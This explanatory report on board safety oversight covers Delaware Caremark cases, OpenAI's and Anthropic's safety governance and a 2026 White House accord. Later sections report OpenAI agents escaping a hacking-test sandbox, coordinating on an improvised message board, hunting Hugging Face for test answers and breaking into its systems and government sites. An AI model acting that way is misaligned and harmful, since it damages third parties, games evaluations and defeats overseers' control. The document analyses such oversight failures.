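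Clovis's board had much more information than Blue Bell's. One of its committees was responsible for overseeing compliance with FDA rules. The directors included a Harvard medical professor who had run clinical trials, and the board reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. Judge Slights found it hard to see how the shareholders could prove that the board had no reporting system (*In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2019).

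But he let them argue that the directors had ignored what they learned through the system. Clovis publicly claimed that about 60% of patients responded to the drug, but a slide shown to the board in 2014 marked the response rate as "Unconfirmed". In July 2015 the whole board signed a document for investors that repeated the 60% figure, and Clovis raised more than $316 million. Three months later, another slide showed the directors a rate of 46%, which mixed confirmed and unconfirmed results, beside a confirmed rate for Tagrisso. In November, after the FDA insisted on confirmed results, Clovis announced a rate of 28% to 34%, and its shares immediately fell by 70%.

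The directors replied that the FDA had allowed unconfirmed results in interim reports and that the rule was too technical for them to notice the problem. Slights could not settle these disputes before hearing the evidence. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to show that the board had caused their losses, because the drug may not have worked.

*Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Walsh and Mozal, 2019) describes Clovis as the first Caremark claim to survive a motion to dismiss after the Blue Bell ruling. If the allegations are right, the case also shows a weakness in setting rules before a clinical trial, because Clovis had chosen a well-known standard for counting patients but its directors did not insist on it when a rival was ahead.

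### Boeing's board before the 737 MAX crashes

From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five permanent committees, for audit, finance, pay, special programmes, and governance. None was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

Shareholders alleged that Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on financial risks. They also alleged that the committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the start of the aircraft's development and its grounding in March 2019. The judge summarised their complaint in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021).

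The directors had reasons to pay attention to safety before the MAX crashed. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's new 787 after a series of battery fires, and accident investigators later found misleading claims about the battery in the company's safety assessments. Boeing also agreed to pay $12 million in fines in a 2015 settlement with the FAA.

Zurn ruled that the shareholders had plausibly alleged both that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety and that it had then ignored a warning, the first crash. But she dismissed their claims against Boeing's executives, because the shareholders had not shown that the board could not pursue those claims itself. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the judge had seen only a partial record and said they were confident about the full one.

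The parties agreed to settle in November 2021, before a trial could test either side's account. The settlement provided for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing. It also helped make the new oversight harder to undo by requiring a board committee on aerospace safety, which Boeing had already created, and at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. The chief executive could no longer chair the board.

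### The second Boeing case

Shareholders sued again after the door plug blew out of a 737 in January 2024. The same judge dismissed the case in August 2026. *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board that by then was discussing safety at every meeting, and a safety committee that had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

The ruling shows what a safety committee receives, which outsiders rarely see. Boeing's managers regularly sent the committee reports on accidents and other incidents, factory errors, missing records and employees' complaints, along with plans for dealing with these problems. In June 2023 they reported that the amount of work Boeing had to redo had risen by 2.4% since 2022. In December 2023, a month before the blowout, the committee heard that employees had used the Speak Up reporting system less than the year before.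 Many employees distrusted the system, so the drop did not necessarily mean they had fewer concerns.

Zurn found that none of these reports had warned the directors of continuing lawbreaking or a serious danger that they had a duty to act on, and many were unrelated to the cause of the blowout. She wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

In the two Boeing cases, directors faced a real prospect of personal liability when the board had no safety committee, but not when it had a busy one, despite the factory's long-running problems with its removal records. The committee may have prevented other accidents that nobody knows about, but its meetings and reports protected the directors whether or not that work made the aircraft safer.

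### How much the duty changes

The Caremark duty gives directors a personal reason to ask about safety and to keep a record that they asked. After the Blue Bell ruling, Jones Day advised companies in *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors Oversight* (2019) to make sure their efforts and records showed that safety was a priority. After the first Boeing ruling, Weil Gotshal (2021) suggested that documenting oversight may matter even more in a lawsuit than the oversight itself.

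Boards may not have taken this advice, and taking it may not have made anyone safer. Researchers could test whether the ruling mattered by comparing Delaware companies with similar companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after 2019. If it did, the Delaware companies should have added more safety committees than the others. Researchers would then need to check whether those committees changed any decisions because, as Krawiec warned, a company can copy the parts that a court will look for.

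Those parts can be fairly modest. In *Marchand*, Strine lists several earlier cases that judges dismissed because the board had some system in place. In one, employees had broken the law on reporting suspicious transactions, which cost their bank $50 million. In another, Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. General Motors' failures had killed customers, but its board received reports about risk, and the shareholders could argue only that the reporting should have been better. Judges have a good reason to be lenient, since they know less than directors about running a car company. But this leniency means that a lawsuit can punish a board much more easily for having no system than for having a poor one.

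The duty may encourage vague reporting. Directors are at risk if they hear nothing about safety or if they ignore a precise warning. They are safest with regular reports that describe general risks and say that managers are working on them, like the reports that reduced the pump engineer's finding to an amber square.

The duty is also weaker for products that are dangerous but legal. Slights said that directors are more likely to be liable for failing to monitor whether the company obeys the law than for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. Food, drugs and aircraft all have detailed safety rules, so a board that ignores a hazard may also be ignoring a violation. When a company's product has few rules, shareholders have fewer grounds for a claim against the board.

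Finally, the duty exists to protect the company and its shareholders. In the first Boeing case, Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims were the people who died and their families, but the case before her concerned the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors had lost. The settlement money went to the company. (States can bring cases of their own, such as California's suit against OpenAI, which a later section covers.)

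Suppose the directors in the release example receive the safety committee's estimate of a 1% chance of disaster, discuss it properly and release the product anyway. If the release is legal, they have probably met the Caremark duty, which required them to find out about the danger but not to count the $95 billion of harm to other people. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for business decisions that turn out badly, so the directors would probably also have been protected if they had chosen to wait.

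## AI lab safety committees on paper

The Caremark duty protects a company's owners. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have also adopted rules meant to protect everyone else. Both are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Both companies have therefore given another body some power over their decisions. OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic has a trust that can replace most of its directors.

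### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, three other directors and five employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). The employees knew the models well, but they worked for Altman, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

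Four months later, OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee without Altman or the staff. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. But the committee would learn about a model's safety tests largely from briefings by the company's leaders, whose work it was supposed to check.

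The committee's powers became harder to take away in October 2025. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

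The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes OpenAI's safety committee part of the nonprofit. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), called this a "pretty active role" and said it was unusual for a minority shareholder, as the nonprofit is, to oversee a company this way.

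The agreement also requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when it decides on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The people holding the veto must therefore count the harm to everyone, as the release example required. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction, so they can weigh the cost of a delay against the danger to the public.

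Kolter can't join the company's board while he chairs the committee, but he can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The company must also give the nonprofit whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the company to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. This gives the committee a kind of outside supervisor, but the attorney general's office is not equipped like a bank regulator. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a major change in the company's ownership or mission, but the agreement has no similar provision for reviewing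 a model.

The scope of the committee's approval right is also unclear. The agreement mentions halting releases, but a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Whether the committee can veto a training run or an internal test depends on what counts as "safety and security". OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring.

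### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI's researchers find that a new model is very good at breaking into computer networks. They report this to the Safety Advisory Group, a management committee. The group uses the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *frontier safety framework* (its published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards). It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation.

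Altman, or someone he chooses, decides whether to release the model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He can reject the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee can then ask for more information, require stronger safeguards or halt the release.

The committee is in a similar position at the end of this process to the board committee at the insulin pump company. If the researchers test the model badly, or the advisory group wrongly decides it falls below a threshold, the committee may see nothing worrying. Kolter can ask for the raw results, but he has to suspect a problem first.

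The framework was out of date in September 2026. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. Not For Private Gain also complained that it did not specify safeguards for models in the highest risk category, "critical", even though OpenAI had just put a model there. OpenAI had promised an update. Without one, the committee would have no preset standard for judging the company's safeguards, just as the VIGOR committee had no rule for heart problems.

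### Directors who sit on both boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The safety committee's other members therefore had to both help run the company and decide whether to block its products. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, but one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

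Even a director who serves only on the nonprofit's board has some of this conflict. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company, so a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the nonprofit less money for charity.

The two states gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would stay off the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead a team there. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

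In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% chance that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within a year, and a 15% chance within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. His main concern was that AI systems might soon do AI research without human help and improve very quickly, while still pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

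Few companies appoint a director who has just said in public that their industry might kill most people, so Christiano's appointment suggests that OpenAI did not choose him because he would agree with management. It also gives the committee a second AI researcher, who is more likely to notice if a test is too easy. But he has one vote, and he wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", not by his decision to join.

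The committee may also have too few staff to support it. All its members work part-time. Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, though it had hired several people to give away money. The agreement with California entitles the nonprofit to ask for more staff, so this would be one of the easier weaknesses to fix.

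### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first it chose one of five directors, a number due to rise to a majority over time or as Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now chooses four of seven. It reached a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, as Anthropic announced at the time.

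Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its prospectus, a company called Founder LLC holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so new investors can never outvote it on those matters (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). The seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide by majority how to vote that share (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Four of them can therefore choose the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

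NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. Its power to choose directors also gives it no direct way to stop a release. If the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model in a week, they could try to persuade the directors to intervene. If that failed, they could replace the four directors they had appointed with people who would vote to stop the release, but this would be difficult to do in a week. The power to replace directors is better suited to a company that has been drifting away from its mission for a year.

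Together, the founders and employees may also be able to overrule the trust, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote through another class of share, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. The trust's independence depends partly on who picks the trustees, and the founders helped choose the first ones.

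Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither runs part of the company. But because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules on independent committees. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

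It is harder to tell who at Anthropic has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who had looked at the arrangements, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make the decision. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then sent their decision and the supporting report to the board and the trust before the release. Both bodies had a chance to object, but the policy did not require their approval. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

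Anthropic's trustees have fewer conflicts of interest than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors, but OpenAI's committee has a clearer right to stop a product. That right would probably matter more if a dangerous release were a few days away.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The safety frameworks that the other large developers published in 2025 mostly leave release decisions to executives and staff. Google DeepMind gives much of the work to internal councils. Co-founder Shane Legg led its AGI Safety Council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council. Both councils are management committees, so the chief executive can overrule them.

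Under Meta's framework, a leadership team reviews the remaining risks and approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. At Microsoft, executive officers or people they choose make the decision. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a framework that relied on "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks. This resembles the UK rules that make one bank manager answerable for each risk, but no regulator approves xAI's choice of risk owners or can punish them for negligence.

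Founders also have unusual power at two of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI, and SpaceX's share listing concentrated power in his hands. Either man can therefore remove a safety committee's members.

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Meta $5 billion over its handling of users' data and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee of directors. Only a supermajority of the board can dismiss the committee's members, which limits what Zuckerberg can do alone. The order covers privacy, not dangerous AI models, but it shows that a regulator can make a committee more independent even at a company its founder controls.

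### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among the signatories. The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
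2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but it lacks the public supervisors that Arndorfer and Minto wanted. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

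The fourth layer does not give the board committee the power to stop a release. A committee that must ensure the company fixes problems might reasonably claim that power, but a chief executive could reply that the company will fix them after the launch. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, so the auditors may have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat had before the experiment.

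Government officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance with the accord. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The promise about the committees is also rather weak, since a company can keep it by trying to hold one meeting.

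OpenAI has two committees that might count as corporate safety committees. The Safety and Security Committee has more power, but it belongs to the nonprofit. The company's own Audit and Risk Committee consists only of independent directors, but they may know less about AI.

The table compares the committee required by the accord with the bodies that already exist at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Property | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust and board committee | The accord's board committee |
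|---|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Can halt a release | Trust can replace four of seven directors; unclear who can halt a release | Not mentioned |
| Independence | Chair and Christiano are not on the company's board; other members sat on both boards as of September 2026 | Trustees have no financial stake; founders control the election of three directors | Required but not defined |
| Access to information | Briefings from company leaders; chair can attend company board meetings | Trust gets advance notice of some important board decisions | Reports from staff and auditors |
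| Staff and budget | Can demand reasonable help from the company; no known staff of its own in September 2026 | Five trustees and a committee of two directors | Not mentioned |
| Outside supervisor | Attorneys general of California and Delaware, with limited powers | No equivalent of OpenAI's agreement with the states | None |

### What the law requires of AI labs

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain what internal governance the company uses to make sure its staff carry it out, but the company decides whether that governance includes a board committee. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

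SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more for committees. A large developer must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer's warning could then reach the board without going through her manager, which the warning about the insulin pump could not do. But because the reports may be shared only quarterly, a warning made a week before a launch could reach the board after it.

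Requiring a company to follow its published framework can also encourage it to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, while under the newer document it "may" seek outside input. The newer document also applies mainly to models OpenAI releases, and much less to those it uses internally. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California might have no grounds to fine it.

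Anthropic also has two documents, but the one written for regulators is broader in some ways. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are not among the thresholds listed for the Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Large developers must publish how they manage serious risks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like SB 53, the act provides information that outsiders can check, but it does not give safety committees a veto.

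The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on how a company should organise itself. Developers who sign it must divide responsibility for severe risks among the managers who handle them, the people who monitor them, those who check the work, and a body that oversees the whole process, such as a board risk committee. The executive who monitors the risks can't also run the research or product development that creates them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company could still comply if a committee oversaw the process but the chief executive decided whether to release a model.

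## What AI lab safety committees have done so far

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked the company to delay a model. This testimony is the best evidence so far that a safety committee at an AI lab has used its powers. But in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part in a break-in at another company. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs since May, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about those signs.

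### Early attempts at Google, Axon and OpenAI

In March 2019 Google announced a panel of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the panel nine days after announcing it. The panel never reviewed a product, so its collapse mainly shows how hard it can be to choose members whom employees will accept.

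Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, had an outside ethics board with some influence. In 2019 the company followed its advice not to put face recognition in body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and despite the vote, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, perhaps because of the public row.

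OpenAI's board had more power than either panel, because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

It is less clear how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it and, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. But Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that former directors have since testified that they raised concerns about safety processes.

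They gave this testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. That remains an allegation. The judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*).

### Two formal requests for delay

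In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, would not say whether it had ever held back a model, because its proceedings are confidential (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). As a witness in the Musk trial in May 2026, he said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

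He was under oath, so the two requests count as documented. But the public doesn't know which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI fixed during them. OpenAI also had a reason to present its nonprofit as a strong overseer, because Musk wanted the court to undo the company's restructuring (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

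The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If a committee won't finish its review until it has seen certain data, the staff have a reason to collect that data earlier next time. It is less clear why managers didn't push back. They may respect the committee, or the delays may have been too short to be worth contesting.

### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models are at hacking. It turns off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test and runs it in a *sandbox*, a group of computers that it tries to isolate from the internet. In July 2026, agents got out of the sandbox and searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

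Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on the company's servers and copied four private collections of its software.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. It gives a fairly detailed account of what the staff saw, but not of what they told the committee.

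| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw or did | What the committee heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and noticed forbidden internet access | Unknown |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Unknown |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software server, and took it offline | Unknown |
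| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after partial repairs | Unknown |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the attack of 11–13 July, and they stopped the test | OpenAI said on 21 July that it was briefing the committee |

Some staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders who dealt with the server failure in July did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. In the insulin pump example, a warning became weaker as it moved up the company. At OpenAI, the warning did not even reach the managers deciding whether the tests were safe to resume.

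OpenAI acknowledges that it responded poorly to early signs, some of which should have prompted action sooner (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

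When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company's review of the attack had the committee's oversight. Both statements come from the company, which hasn't said whether the committee changed anything in the review.

If the committee had heard nothing before the attack, its power to stop a release could not have helped. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no release decision would have brought it to the committee's attention. If members knew about the earlier incidents and let the tests continue, they showed poor judgement, and better reporting alone would not fix that.

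OpenAI has since introduced a rule that resembles the stopping limits in drug trials. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June might have had to stop the test if the system had rated the alert that severe.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model that had led it. In August it announced a pause in *reinforcement learning* on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It describes the cost and delay to its research as significant.

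In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission. A few days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

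These pauses are documented, and they probably cost OpenAI far more than machine guards cost the factory owners in Bangladesh, but the committee's part in them is unknown. Beaumont attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. OpenAI's account of the August pause does not mention the committee. The closest evidence is the company's statement in July that it was briefing the committee on controls that slowed research, though the committee may have demanded those controls or only heard about them.

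OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. It had just attacked another company, and by September California was investigating. Even before the attack, the Trump administration had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Managers might have acted the same way without a committee, or they might have paused because they expected the committee to block a release if they didn't. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing the dates of the committee's requests, which would reveal little about its models.

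### Who helps the committee

The committee has no known staff of its own, and Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Although the nonprofit holds the veto, he called it a "grantmaking organization".

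This doesn't prove that the committee works alone, because the company may lend it staff without announcing it. Not For Private Gain, one of OpenAI's strongest critics, rated OpenAI as compliant with its promise to let the committee require safeguards, because of Kolter's testimony. It rated OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with its promise to give the committee enough staff and resources.

The committee also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and moved work on biological and hacking risks into the teams that build them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for this change. A central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", while analysts who sit with the engineers learn more. But the analysts may come to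 share the engineers' views, as control staff at banks can.

Critics have also questioned the members' financial interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year after the restructuring, *Musk v. Altman* revealed that Adam D'Angelo, one of the committee's first members, had a personal stake in Cerebras, a chip maker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. There is no evidence that this influenced a safety decision, but a stake in a supplier gives a member some reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

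### Three dismissed employees write to the committee

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the abrupt way OpenAI had dismissed them was making colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

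Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said he had tried to follow policies the company was still writing. Mikita Balesni had been working with other labs on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so people can check it for signs of trouble. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed. Jasmine Wang had already asked to give up her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there. She said she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to the press.

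OpenAI's side is known mostly second-hand. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three had improperly shared information while working with outside safety groups. The dismissals are documented, but a letter by the people who lost their jobs is not enough for outsiders to judge whether the firings were justified.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and state clearly how employees may work with other organisations. It is not publicly known whether the committee replied. The committee had good reason to look into the matter, since two of the three researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation that it was overseeing. If OpenAI's researchers become as wary of reporting problems as many Boeing employees were, the committee may lose warnings that it can't get from managers.

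### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and the company on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so "without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its tests. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

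The complaint's opening paragraphs blame a culture that put growth before safety. They do not discuss the Safety and Security Committee, and where they mention oversight, they mostly mean the monitoring of agents. But the state is suing both the company and the nonprofit, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit. The case could therefore reveal what the committee knew, as shareholder lawsuits did for the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing.

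The state and OpenAI differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But OpenAI reported that its investigation started with its own security alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore detected suspicious activity itself, but only about a week after the attack began.

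The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by handing over little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This allegation matters because he is the closest thing the committee has to an outside supervisor. Without more information, he can't easily tell whether the company ignored the committee.

News coverage of the suit included no direct reply from OpenAI. Johnson (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that he had asked for one. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quoted earlier statements in which OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was building stronger controls and more isolated test environments.

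### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access". On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls *embedded assessors*. OpenAI said the assessors would also help it meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

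| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of how its models behave | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
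| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

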